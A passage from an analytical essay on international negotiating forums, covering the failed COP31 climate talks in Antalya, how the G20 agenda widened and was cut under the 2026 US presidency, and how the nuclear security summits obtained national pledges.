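The climate regime changed partly in the ways Depledge had recommended. The Copenhagen conference of 2009 ended badly, with a small group of leaders drafting an accord that the full conference only took note of. But in Durban in 2011 the parties agreed to negotiate a deal that would apply to all. In Warsaw in 2013 they replaced the divisive word "commitments" with "contributions", which eased the north–south dispute in roughly the way the clean development mechanism had eased the dispute over joint implementation. Outside the talks, the United States and China announced emissions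 targets together in November 2014. Depledge had written that geopolitical shifts could restart a regime but that nobody could engineer them.

| Dragging force in 2006 | By Paris, 2015 | By Antalya, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North–south divide | softer, since every country sets its own plan | sharp again, mainly over finance |
| Complexity | no better | more than 100 agenda items |
| Poor communication | better, with much informal preparation | several groups complained that nobody had consulted them |
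| Decision rules | unchanged | unchanged |
| Obstruction | present, but not enough to stop a deal | present |
| Absence of the United States | active, and working with China | leaving the convention |
| Weak implementation | weak | weak: even full delivery of current plans leaves warming of about 2.6°C |

The consensus rule cannot by itself explain why the parties fail, because they adopted the Paris Agreement under it. It seems to matter most when other conditions are bad. Depledge lists forces that drag on the talks but does not say how much each one matters, so the list would fit almost any outcome. If a conference succeeds, one can always say that some of the forces had eased.

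Paris also succeeded by moving the hardest decisions out of the conference. Governments no longer needed anyone's consent to set their own targets, and much of the process now runs without new agreement. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new national plans, according to the draft pact in Antalya, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The parties still need consensus on collective questions, above all the future of fossil fuels and who pays.

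Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, makes the strongest case that the process has worked. In Stiell (2026), *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, he maintains that without UN cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, compared with about 2.6°C if governments carry out all current pledges. The draft pact made the same comparison more cautiously, attributing the higher figure to "some projections" from before Paris. The drop in projected warming is progress on paper, but it does not measure what the conferences achieved. Solar and wind power became much cheaper over the same years, partly because of national subsidies that some governments would have paid anyway. The additionality problem arises here too, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the conferences.

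### Antalya, November 2026

Turkey hosted COP31 and its environment minister, Murat Kurum, presided, while Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. They wanted a *cover decision*, the overarching political text of a conference, to be called the Antalya Pact. No treaty requires a cover decision, but a presidency can use one to bring together political questions that are missing from the formal agenda or cannot be settled under it.

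The central dispute was over the phrase "transitioning away from fossil fuels". The parties had called for this at COP28 in Dubai in 2023, and many governments wanted the Antalya conference to repeat the call or add a plan for carrying it out. Carbon Brief's *COP30* describes the compromise the parties had accepted at COP30, under which the Brazilian president prepared voluntary "roadmaps" outside the formal UN process. Librizzi and Pulgar-Vidal report that 126 parties supported language on fossil fuels in Antalya.

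The final draft left the words out. Its preamble instead recalled the Dubai agreement "in its entirety". Depledge listed this recycling of old text as a sign of ossification. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the draft reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and acknowledged that temperatures would probably pass it within years. The draft also set the aims of supplying 35 per cent of final energy use from electricity by 2035, and of expanding carbon capture to billions of tonnes.

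At least 32 countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026), including several states highly exposed to climate change and the EU, whose 27 members make up most of that number. The Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize and Panama objected, according to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #6* (2026). A vice-president from Azerbaijan, standing in for Kurum, declared there was no consensus.

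The meeting closed at 7.33 on Sunday evening, almost 50 hours late and the longest in the series. Carbon Brief had invited its readers to guess the finishing time, and none of the more than 230 entries had the conference ending on schedule, according to its *SWEEPSTAKE* (2026). The middle guess was still about 21 hours too early. By the close, many delegations had gone home, and the organisers feared losing the quorum they needed to make decisions.

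The collapse was strange because critics usually blame the consensus rule for protecting oil exporters, yet this time the exporters could accept the text and governments that wanted a stronger one blocked it. Those governments still cared what the text contained, so blocking it was less ritualistic than adopting a weak declaration would have been.

### Who caused the collapse?

Bowen's account treats the two sides alike. He told Australian broadcasters that European negotiators, among others, would not give up the reference to fossil fuels, and that the Saudi reply was "these words must be out", as Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP We Need #7*. Those who blame the oil exporters point out that every party had accepted the reference in Dubai, so they see a country that demands its removal as the one breaking consensus.

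Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, blame the EU. They describe a threat to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition, relying heavily on unnamed sources for what happened behind closed doors. They report that the EU claimed the support of 130 countries, but groups adding up to more than 100 developing countries did not back the demand. These totals cannot both be right as they stand, because together they exceed the convention's membership. Some governments probably backed the wording individually while their negotiating group did not. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, also blamed the EU and argued that its members had been ready to accept the final text.

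Another explanation involves money. *Le Monde* criticised Europe's reluctance to provide more climate finance, and the Marshall Islands' envoy complained that her country's partners had come "with empty hands". Developing countries did not get the clear baseline they wanted for last year's promise to triple adaptation funding. A better offer on finance might have won more support for the fossil-fuel wording, although it is hard to see what sum would have persuaded Saudi Arabia.

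Finally, some commentators blame the presidency. An editorial in *The Hindu* criticised the leadership for pushing a cover text early, although these texts usually come late and summarise what negotiators have achieved. Chatterjee and Kung add that between Thursday and the early hours of Sunday, delegates saw no new texts and several groups heard nothing from the presidency. Better management would have reduced suspicion, but if the EU and Saudi Arabia had each told Bowen the truth about their limits, it could not have produced a sentence acceptable to both.

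### What the parties adopted all the same

The conference produced 46 formal decisions by Librizzi and Pulgar-Vidal's count, although some newspapers reported that it had ended without any agreement. According to Øvrebø's *Dette skjedde på COP31* (2026), a Norwegian survey of the results, the parties set up an expert group on adaptation indicators and gave the fund for adaptation projects 5 per cent of the income from a new UN carbon market. They also extended their programme on a "just transition" for workers by three years and agreed to phase in a related support mechanism. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) judged the results on just transition and on aid after climate disasters to be fairly limited or procedural. Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries voluntarily signed up to the 35 per cent electricity target.

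The parties could not agree on their work programme for cutting emissions or on guidance for national climate plans. Under Rule 16, both items moved to the next session, along with the item on decision-making. A separate discussion of how to reform the conferences also stalled. The presidency had included a passage on reform in its draft pact, but it was dropped when the pact failed. Talks on reform resume in Bonn in June 2027.

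The conference did well on technical matters and on support for poorer countries, but badly on the questions closest to the convention's purpose. This is consistent with Depledge's remark that pockets of learning can survive inside an ossifying regime.

### Smaller meetings, fewer meetings, or votes

The first conference, in 1995, drew about 4,000 people. Attendance grew to about 10,000 in Kyoto in 1997, 30,000 in Paris in 2015, and more than 80,000 in Dubai in 2023. It has since fallen, to 56,000 registered delegates at COP30, according to the trade publication OGN. Most attendees come for the events around the talks and do not negotiate.

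In November 2024, during COP29 in Baku, the Club of Rome, a network of scientists and former politicians, and other experts published an open letter calling the conferences "no longer fit for purpose". The signatories included Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, and Christiana Figueres, who led the climate secretariat when the parties adopted the Paris Agreement. They asked for smaller, more frequent meetings focused on implementation, stricter criteria for choosing hosts, better tracking of finance and limits on the influence of fossil-fuel lobbyists. Figueres and others later stressed that they still considered the process essential and wanted to improve it.

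Governments have since made more detailed proposals. In Antalya, the Environmental Integrity Group, which includes Switzerland and Mexico, suggested multi-year planning, a threshold for new agenda items, expiry dates for items in abeyance, caps on delegations and a conference every two or three years. It also proposed adopting the draft rules, including the voting rule. Panama wanted simple-majority decisions when consensus fails. After the collapse, Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, said the EU would propose changes to decision-making because a small minority had captured the process, though he admitted they would be hard to pass.

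Stiell's own plan of 3 December is narrower. His secretariat will advise presidencies more directly, work jointly with past, present and future hosts, and keep up diplomacy through the year. The plan does not drop consensus (The Straits Times, *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks*, 2026). Stiell could hardly have gone further, since the secretariat works for the parties and only they can change the rules.

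Most of these ideas deal with the size and frequency of the meetings. Expiry dates would clear blocked items, and fewer conferences would save a lot of money, but neither would overcome Saudi Arabia's objection to a sentence about fossil fuels. Only voting would do that, and its effects depend on the threshold. The EU has no vote beyond those of its members, so the maximum is 197. The table applies three thresholds to Antalya and adds a hypothetical text on finance from the G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, which has 134 members.

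| Text put to a vote | Assumed votes in favour | Simple majority (99) | Two-thirds (132) | Three-quarters (148) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil-fuel wording | 126 | passes | fails | fails |
| Final draft of the pact, if all but 32 countries accept it | 165 | passes | passes | passes |
| Finance text, if the whole G77 votes for it | 134 | passes | passes | fails |

These figures are rough. They assume that every country votes, but abstentions would lower the number of votes needed, and the G77 is rarely united. Many governments that tolerated the final draft would also have preferred stronger wording and might have voted against the draft. Still, under a two-thirds rule, the usual compromise, the conference might well have adopted the pact the EU rejected, without the wording the EU wanted. The order of voting would also matter, because a majority able to amend the draft first could have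 restored the fossil-fuel wording.

The states that consensus protects have a stronger case for it than critics sometimes admit. The Arab Group treats consensus as the only legitimate basis for decisions, and in Antalya other developing countries also asked the presidency to respect their red lines. Rich countries are wary of majority voting because recipients could approve payments that a minority of donors would have to make. Small states would lose the power to block decisions, although a lone objector such as Bolivia already risks being ignored. Most conference decisions are also not legally binding. If every large oil producer lost a vote on production, the result would send a signal to campaigners and investors, but the producers would still control their output.

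Some governments prefer to work around the consensus rule. According to Euronews' *EU pushes to overhaul UN climate summits after COP31 collapse* (2026), the EU wants to preserve the UN process while relying on smaller coalitions of willing countries. In arms control, governments have gone further and negotiated a treaty elsewhere.

### What leaving a blocked forum costs

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 member states, is the standard example of a forum stalled by its consensus rule. The Conference and its predecessors negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the bans on biological and chemical weapons, but it has negotiated no treaty since 1996. Its members need consensus even to adopt a programme of work, so one state can prevent negotiations from starting. In 2009 they agreed on a programme that included talks on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons.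 Pakistan then blocked the steps needed to begin, because a ban on future production would have left India with a larger stock than Pakistan. The members still meet for about 24 weeks a year, under a presidency that changes every four weeks.

The last treaty they worked on, the ban on nuclear tests, also had to be adopted elsewhere. India refused to join consensus on the text in 1996, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. Thirty years later, India has not signed and the treaty is still not in force. Going around India did produce a text and a strong norm against testing, since only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century.

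Campaigners against landmines met a similar obstacle in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members also decide by consensus. In 1996 they agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 and sign a complete ban. The negotiators met in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, failed to get them and withdrew. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. After talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, stalled in the same convention in 2006, Norway repeated the method. In Dublin in 2008, 107 states adopted a ban.

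Both treaties had considerable effects. Members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and for years few governments anywhere laid new ones. Downs and colleagues would ask how many of these states would have given up their mines anyway. Some surely would have, since the keenest governments joined first. Still, destroying usable weapons is a larger step than most declarations involve.

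The main drawback was limited membership. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined neither treaty, so the bans do not cover many of the largest arsenals. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine from 2023. Russia's absence later weakened the mine ban when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026, arguing that they could not give up a weapon that a hostile neighbour kept.

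The original forum suffered too. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a weaker agreement on cluster munitions under the old convention. It would have covered some of the big stockpiles outside the ban. More than 50 governments refused, mostly because they thought it would legitimise weapons they had already outlawed. They may have been right, but the large military powers ended up with no new limits on cluster munitions.

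Climate coalitions would face an extra difficulty because countries outside them also benefit from their emission cuts, whereas a state that clears its own minefields protects its own people whatever others do. A climate agreement without the main producers and consumers of fossil fuels would therefore lose more than the mine ban did, unless its members could make staying outside expensive, for example through tariffs on imports with high emissions. The EU's carbon border charge does this, and developing countries were already complaining about it in Antalya.

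## Rotating hosts and widening agendas: the G20

A rule of procedure puts unfinished business back on the agenda of the climate conferences. The G20 has hardly any rules, but its agenda has also grown. A different government runs it each year, and many have added a subject of their own while keeping most of the subjects they inherited.

### How the G20 works

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Heads of government first met as the G20 in Washington in November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, and have met at least once a year since. The members are 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. The G20 has no charter or permanent secretariat, and its members decide by consensus.

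The government that holds the presidency chooses the year's priorities, invites guests, chairs the meetings and drafts the declaration. Preparations for the summit run on two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks run the finance track, which had six working groups in 2025. The sherpa track, named after the sherpas, the senior officials who prepare the summit for their leaders, covers everything else and had 15. Many groups end their year with a meeting of ministers.

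At Cannes in 2011, the leaders agreed to rotate the presidency among five regional groups of countries. They also formalised the *troika*, in which the previous, current and next hosts work together to keep some continuity, but it has been a weak substitute for a secretariat. The South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025) includes a survey of members after the first full cycle of presidencies. Of the 21 members, 20 answered, and fewer than half agreed that the troika had effectively followed up past commitments. International organisations supply more of the group's institutional memory. OECD staff, for example, have supported the group's tax work for years, and three-quarters of members thought such organisations monitored commitments well when asked to.

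### How a host's theme stays on the agenda

Tourism shows how a subject can become a lasting part of the G20's agenda. Leaders mentioned it in passing in 2012 and 2019. In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped most travel, the Saudi presidency set up a tourism working group, which wrote guidelines on safe travel. The next year, under Italy's presidency, leaders endorsed guidelines for the industry's future. As travel recovered, the group moved on to sustainability, innovation and small businesses. The leaders' declarations of 2022 and 2024 contained no tourism deliverables, but the group still existed in 2025. By then about 40 per cent of members considered the G20's work on tourism and culture ineffective.

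Other subjects followed a similar route. Leaders acknowledged the internet economy in 2015, China convened a task force on it in 2016, and Italy made that a working group in 2021. Argentina created a group on education in 2018 and Italy one on culture in 2021. Brazil turned an occasional gathering on research into a working group in 2024. In Channel Africa's *G20 leaders receive report on forum’s achievements, future focus*, South Africa's sherpa recalled that the sherpa track had only about six groups in 2012 and has since gained roughly two every three years.

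Several things probably discourage a new host from closing a group. The host can announce a new initiative at its summit, but gets little credit for ending an old one. It needs every other member to agree to its own theme, including the government whose theme it would drop, which also sits in the troika. Every member country has ministry staff assigned to the subject and a minister who likes attending the annual meeting. Keeping the group requires no decision, and the next host faces the same choice with one more group to consider.

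The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has counted the commitments in every leaders' declaration and sorted them by subject. It defines a commitment as a specific, public promise of future action that the members make together. The table uses counts from Kirton (2026), *G20@20 Review’s Recommendations and G20 Compliance*.

| Summit | Commitments | Subjects with at least one | Share on macroeconomic policy and financial regulation |
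|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2008 | 95 | 8 | 66% |
| Los Cabos, 2012 | 180 | 15 | 48% |
| Hangzhou, 2016 | 213 | 20 | 23% |
| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | 174 | 22 | 6% |

The number of commitments has gone up and down, with a peak of 531 at Hamburg in 2017, but the range of subjects has widened steadily. Health first appeared with 33 commitments at Brisbane in 2014 and has been in every declaration since. Some subjects have dropped out, such as terrorism, which had 24 commitments at Hamburg and none at Rio. Commitments on the G20's own accountability, such as promises to report on progress, numbered between 2 and 17 a summit until 2016. Leaders then made almost none for eight years, while the agenda kept widening.

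Some members told the South African G20 Presidency that a broad agenda makes the group more legitimate, since poorer countries care more about development and food than about bank capital. The wider agenda also allowed the G20 to adopt principles on artificial intelligence under Japan in 2019, which three-quarters of members considered a milestone. But 80 per cent of members were unhappy with the number of groups in the sherpa track, and one government complained of "inflationary inertia". Three-quarters thought the G20 had become less effective over time, and members mostly blamed geopolitical tension, the breadth of the agenda and poor continuity between hosts.

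### The crisis summits and the years after

Members remember the first summits as the G20's best. In Washington, the leaders adopted an action plan for financial reform and pledged not to raise new trade barriers. In London in April 2009, they announced stimulus worth $5 trillion, agreed to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion, and turned a small committee of regulators into the Financial Stability Board. In Pittsburgh that September, they set up a peer review in which members, with the IMF, examined one another's economic policies.

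Much of this happened. The IMF got its money, and in August 2009 it issued $250 billion in reserves to its members. Regulators agreed on stricter capital rules for banks, known as Basel III, and the Financial Stability Board still exists. The record on other promises is mixed. World Bank economists found in March 2009 that 17 G20 members had already introduced measures restricting trade, although nothing like the tariff war of the 1930s followed. A 2010 agreement to give emerging economies more votes in the IMF took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress delayed it.

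The 5 trillion stimulus figure partly counts spending that governments had already decided on. China had announced its large package a few days before the Washington summit, and the United States had passed its own two months before London. The summits may still have helped, though nobody can say how much of the 5 trillion they caused. A government that borrows to spend loses some of the benefit to imports, so it is more willing to do so when its trading partners do the same.

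The crisis had changed the incentives in the model of ten governments described earlier. Every member stood to lose heavily from a collapse, so for nearly all of them the gain from acting exceeded the burden. That stopped being true when growth returned. Members gave much the same explanation in the South African survey, in which 75 per cent picked the cooperation of 2008 as one of the G20's most effective macroeconomic initiatives and later initiatives scored lower. The pandemic brought a partial revival in 2020, which included suspending more than 5 billion dollars in debt payments owed by the poorest countries, but members rated that response below the one in 2008 and 2009 on almost every count.

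### The Brisbane growth goal

In 2014, a quiet year for the G20, Australia tried to give the group a measurable aim. In February its treasurer persuaded the other finance ministers to promise that by 2018 the group's combined output would be more than 2 per cent higher than the IMF had forecast in October 2013 under existing policies. That meant about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year for five years.

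Each government then wrote a national growth strategy, listing measures such as new infrastructure, childcare that would let more parents work, and simpler rules for business. The other members reviewed the drafts. IMF and OECD staff used economic models to estimate that the measures would add 2.1 per cent if governments carried out all of them. The leaders announced this figure at the Brisbane summit in November 2014.

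In 2015 the same organisations, joined by the World Bank, estimated that the reforms completed by then were worth a little over a third of the goal. Implementation continued, but later hosts launched their own plans. China introduced principles for structural reform in 2016, Germany the Hamburg Action Plan in 2017 and Argentina the Buenos Aires Action Plan in 2018. In every year from 2015 to 2018, world output grew more slowly than the IMF had forecast in 2013. The target date passed without the leaders setting a new growth target. The South African G20 Presidency's account of macroeconomic policy lists the goal among the milestones but gives no result.

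The reforms may have worked even though output fell short of the forecast, because the goal was to do 2 per cent better than without them, and growth without them might have been slower still. Brisbane was unusual in defining its promise this way, but it meant that nobody could check the outcome against published statistics. Assessors had to rely on model estimates of what each reform was worth, and on governments' own choice of which reforms to list. A government could include a measure it had planned for years, or one that its parliament was unlikely to pass.

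Another promise from the same summit lasted longer. The leaders agreed to narrow the gap between men's and women's participation in the workforce by a quarter by 2025. The International Labour Organization (ILO) and the OECD regularly tracked progress using ordinary labour statistics. A decade later in Rio, the leaders committed to a roadmap for going beyond the goal. Women's employment was rising in many countries for other reasons, so the target may have changed little. But each new host received a published measure of the members' progress, which made the goal harder to forget.

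### What the compliance scores measure

The Toronto group also scores whether members keep their promises. It worked with a Russian state academy in Moscow until the reports on the 2022 summit, and the two teams now publish separately. The latest full report is Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*. Its analysts chose 13 of the 174 commitments made at Rio, and tried to reflect the spread of subjects and the host's priorities and to allow comparison between summits. They included only commitments that a member could at least partly fulfil, and an analyst could measure, within a year.

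For each commitment, a member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The analysts average these scores and convert the average S into a percentage with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1). A score of 70 per cent does not mean that governments kept 70 per cent of their promises, because partial compliance earns half credit. A member that partly meets every commitment gets 50 per cent. Saudi Arabia also got 50 per cent after Rio, with two commitments fully met, nine partly met and two failed.

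Average compliance with the Rio summit's commitments was 70 per cent, down from 85 per cent for New Delhi the year before. Brazil and the EU scored highest, at 92 per cent. The United States fell from 94 per cent to 27 after Donald Trump returned to office two months into the period assessed. Its decline explains only a small part of the overall drop, because the other members averaged only about 72 per cent.

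Compliance scores for the Rio summit ranged by subject from 93 per cent on supply chains for the energy transition to 48 per cent on humanitarian aid in Gaza and Lebanon. Kirton reports an average of 71 per cent across all G20 summits, with 81 per cent on macroeconomic policy, 67 on trade and 60 on crime and corruption. *G7 France*, a volume published for the G7's 2026 summit in Évian, puts average compliance for that older group of rich democracies at 78 per cent overall and 70 per cent on trade. By December 2025, compliance was only 25 per cent on the one trade commitment researchers were tracking from that year's G7 summit in Canada.

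The Toronto researchers find higher compliance with climate commitments that have short deadlines, refer to the responsible UN body and come with a meeting of the relevant ministers. Follow-up and references to earlier promises seem to help on employment, and members' monitoring of themselves helps on gender equality. Kirton also concludes that more commitments on a subject generally bring better compliance, which would weaken the case for a shorter agenda.

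That last conclusion is weak. Macroeconomic policy has both the most commitments and the best score, but development comes second in commitments and scores only 68 per cent, while terrorism and migration have few commitments and score 77 and 74 per cent. Governments may also make and keep many promises on a subject because they already agree about it. The other findings have the same problem to some degree, since a host is more likely to attach a deadline to something members are already willing to do.

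The larger weaknesses of compliance scores are that they don't reflect how difficult or how important the promises are. Many promises are easy to keep, as Downs and colleagues would expect. In Rio the leaders undertook to "remain committed" to building better health systems, which almost any new health programme would satisfy. The London summit of 2009, which made large and difficult commitments, scored 62 per cent, while Hamburg, which made 531 commitments, scored 87. A ranking by compliance alone would put London near the bottom, even though it helped to contain a financial crisis.

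The scores also don't account for what governments would have done anyway. After Rio, the United States earned full marks for supporting energy supply chains, including those for critical minerals. The Trump administration wanted secure mineral supplies for its own reasons and did not like the G20's agenda, so the Rio promise probably had little to do with it. The researchers do not claim to measure cause, and they note that a failing score does not necessarily mean a government was unwilling to act. Their work remains the only long public record of what G20 members did after each summit. But the members' own view is less favorable than the percentages suggest, with only one in five telling the South African G20 Presidency that the group was effective at carrying out and monitoring its commitments.

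### The boycott of Johannesburg

South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025 under the theme "solidarity, equality, sustainability". The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the theme anti-American and skipped the foreign ministers' meeting. Trump repeated a debunked claim that South Africa was committing genocide against its white minority, and his government boycotted the leaders' summit in November. The leaders of China, Russia, Mexico and Argentina also stayed away. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can Middle Powers Make the US-Led G20 Relevant?* (2026) describes the summit's turnout of leaders as the lowest in the G20's history.

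Washington urged the other members not to sign a declaration, but they adopted a 30-page one anyway, *South Africa's G20 presidency* (Bradlow, 2025) reports. *The U.S. G20 Presidency* (Sidiropoulos, 2025) argues that this showed a member cannot veto the proceedings by staying away. It also shows how much consensus depends on who attends, since an American delegate could have blocked the text by objecting. The declaration contained 195 commitments, but the G20 Research Group judged that most were weak and largely promised to continue existing work. Very few required anyone to monitor or report on the results.

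South Africa also refused to hand over the presidency at the summit because the United States had sent only a junior official, its chargé d'affaires (the acting head of its embassy), to receive it. Officials completed the transfer quietly a few days later.

### The American presidency of 2026

Rubio promised a "new G20". The American government cut the priorities to three: less regulation, secure and affordable energy, and innovation in artificial intelligence and other new technologies. It replaced the 21 working groups with four, on trade, growth and deregulation, innovation, and "energy abundance". The Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* (2026) found no meetings on health, education or development in the public schedule. Washington recognised only the business group among more than a dozen official groups that represent outside interests, such as trade unions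 and scientists.

The American government also refused South Africa accreditation, which removed the previous host from the troika. South Africa's finance minister said his country would treat the year as "a holiday from the G20" and return under Britain's presidency. Washington invited Poland instead, saying it now has one of the world's 20 largest economies. No charter defines membership, so the other members had no formal procedure for overruling the host. France publicly supported South Africa's right to attend.

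The narrower agenda did not stay purely economic. When finance ministers met in April, they discussed the war that had followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February. They issued no joint statement, and the Americans instead published a chair's statement largely about food and fertiliser. In late June, the sherpas met in Washington to work on the leaders' declaration. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports, citing two anonymous delegates, that the United States had pressed to remove language on poverty, the energy transition and gender, and wanted the text to cover immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". Their account of the private talks may be incomplete.

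The leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. The sherpas will hold their final session from 10 to 12 December to settle remaining disagreements, according to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, will lead its delegation, Волков (2026) reports in *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026. Обновляется*. Washington has not invited the heads of the IMF and World Bank, who normally attend, according to Reuters's *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). Rubio expects 34 countries, fewer than the 42 that sent delegations to Johannesburg. They include 12 to 14 observers, well above the limit of five guest countries that members set in 2010.

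### Renewal, or another swing?

There is a reasonable case for the American cuts. Members had complained for years about overlapping groups and long declarations, and a majority wanted to merge or pause some of the work. But they could not agree on how, and each host had a reason to leave the job to the next, until the United States did it. James Lindsay, writing alongside Sidiropoulos, thinks the administration may be right that the G20 has to return to core economic issues to stay relevant, though he expects other members to wonder whether Washington wants cooperation or obedience.

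But the cuts went well beyond what members had asked for, since most wanted to keep the broad structure of working groups. The cuts also removed things that members valued, as 90 per cent considered the work on health at least somewhat effective and nearly all wanted the IMF and World Bank to remain part of the process. The G20 also relies on those institutions and the troika to keep track of its commitments from one year to the next. An overloaded forum can work better with half as many working groups, but it will find it harder to follow through on its commitments if it also loses the bodies that keep track of them.

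Washington made its cuts by using the host's freedom to set the agenda, which earlier hosts had used to expand it, and those cuts do not bind the next host. Britain takes over after Miami and plans a summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to Reuters, it has privately indicated that it will invite the heads of the IMF and World Bank, and an official said that debt and international finance were likely to be among its priorities. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has written about climate and artificial intelligence as part of the 2027 agenda in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA* (2026). South Africa also expects to return.

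So far the move to a smaller agenda looks like another temporary swing. The South African G20 Presidency's review contains ideas for making a smaller agenda last, such as a few objectives shared by all three troika members, or a standing list of possible working groups from which each host would choose only some. Many members are wary of stronger troika objectives because these would limit the host, and the host's freedom is part of why governments want the job. The AI summits, which also move from host to host, face the same trade-off between continuity and the host's freedom.

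The American year as host could still have a useful side effect. It has interrupted nearly every working group at once, so Britain has to decide which ones to restart, whereas earlier hosts had to decide which to close. The tourism group, for example, would now need a government willing to argue for restarting it. If Britain revives the work on health and debt but not on tourism and culture, more than one host will have chosen a shorter agenda. If all the old groups meet again in 2027, the members will have shown that they would rather complain about the agenda than risk offending one another by cutting it.

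## Deliverables: how the nuclear security summits obtained specific pledges

Leaders of about 50 countries met at four nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016 to discuss how to keep terrorists from getting the material for a nuclear bomb. The organisers wanted each leader to bring a *deliverable*, a specific action that others could later check. In 2010, for example, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, and it had done so by the next summit. A G20 commitment, by contrast, usually belongs to all the members at once, so no single government has to answer for it.

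### Choosing the guests

Terrorists could probably build a crude bomb if they had enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but they cannot make either material themselves. Governments therefore reduce the danger mainly by guarding these materials or getting rid of them. In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama called on governments to secure all vulnerable material within four years and announced a summit on the subject.

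Holgate's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2026) describes how she designed the summits as a White House official. She took over in August 2009, eight months before the first meeting, with little material to work from. Her team first asked what results would justify bringing national leaders together. They chose about 50 countries, which together held more than 98 per cent of the world's weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. Obama wanted a group small enough for real discussion, and meeting outside the UN system let the organisers avoid its procedures.

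Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012) note in *The Nuclear Security Summit* that the United States also invited regional leaders and countries on suspected smuggling routes, so Algeria and Armenia attended although they had none of the material. The guests agreed on little else, since they included India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* lists 47 national delegations at the first summit, 38 of them led by a head of state or government. Later hosts raised the number of delegations to 53.

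The organisers invited leaders because, in Holgate's view, experts already knew how to protect nuclear material, but the political will to take difficult and often expensive decisions was missing. Tobey, who had helped run American nuclear security programmes under President George W. Bush, recalls in *Descending From the Summit* (2016) that many removals and reactor conversions were already in preparation but lacked final approval. A leader's upcoming meeting with Obama gave officials a reason to sign. Gary Samore, who managed the early summits, told Tobey that their main value was to create "an action forcing event".

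Obama's popularity helped too. In 24 countries polled by the Pew Research Center, confidence in the American president rose by an average of 38 percentage points between 2008 and 2009. Tobey thinks foreign leaders wanted to be seen with Obama and were happy to discuss nuclear security in return.

### Asking for each pledge in advance

With 47 delegations, ten-minute speeches alone would have filled about eight hours, so the organisers had to settle most of the substance beforehand. According to NTI, a non-governmental organisation that works on nuclear risks, the sherpas met three times before the 2010 summit, and their deputies met separately. Each sherpa had to be able to speak for the leader and get ministries at home to deliver. Holgate, who led the deputies' meetings, says that many of the sherpas' meetings were about seating, speaking order and the size of delegations. The deputies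 worked on the communiqué, the national pledges and briefings on the threat.

Meanwhile, American embassies approached governments one by one and senior officials called their counterparts, encouraging each government to make a pledge and sometimes offering technical help. The organisers called these pledges *house gifts*. In the model described earlier, a government commits only if it gains more than it gives up. The American approach affected both, because a leader with a good announcement won credit in front of Obama, and outside help made the action cheaper. Canada agreed to pay about $5 million towards removing Mexico's highly enriched uranium and converting the reactor that used it. The United States promised Ukraine help worth more than $60 million, including a new research facility.

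Leaders also adopted a communiqué by consensus, which let reluctant governments weaken it. Cann and her co-authors did not try to track its promises because so many came with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "as soon as possible". But a house gift needed nobody else's consent, so other governments could not stop Chile from shipping its uranium to the United States.

After the first summit, the White House published *Highlights of the National Commitments made at the Nuclear Security Summit* (2010), which listed the pledges country by country. Outsiders could then check them, which would have been harder with the national statements alone because most of those stayed private. The pledges varied a lot in weight. Russia promised to stop producing plutonium, and Norway promised $3.3 million over four years to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. Kazakhstan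 said it would consider hosting a training centre, and South Korea pledged to host the next summit.

### Gift baskets

At the Seoul summit in 2012, groups of countries began to make joint pledges, or *gift baskets*. Any participant could propose one, and the only real requirement was that other countries support it (Cann, Davenport and Parker, *The Nuclear Security Summit*, 2016). Some had three signatories and others as many as 35. They covered subjects such as smuggling, the transport of nuclear material and the security of radioactive sources in hospitals and industry.

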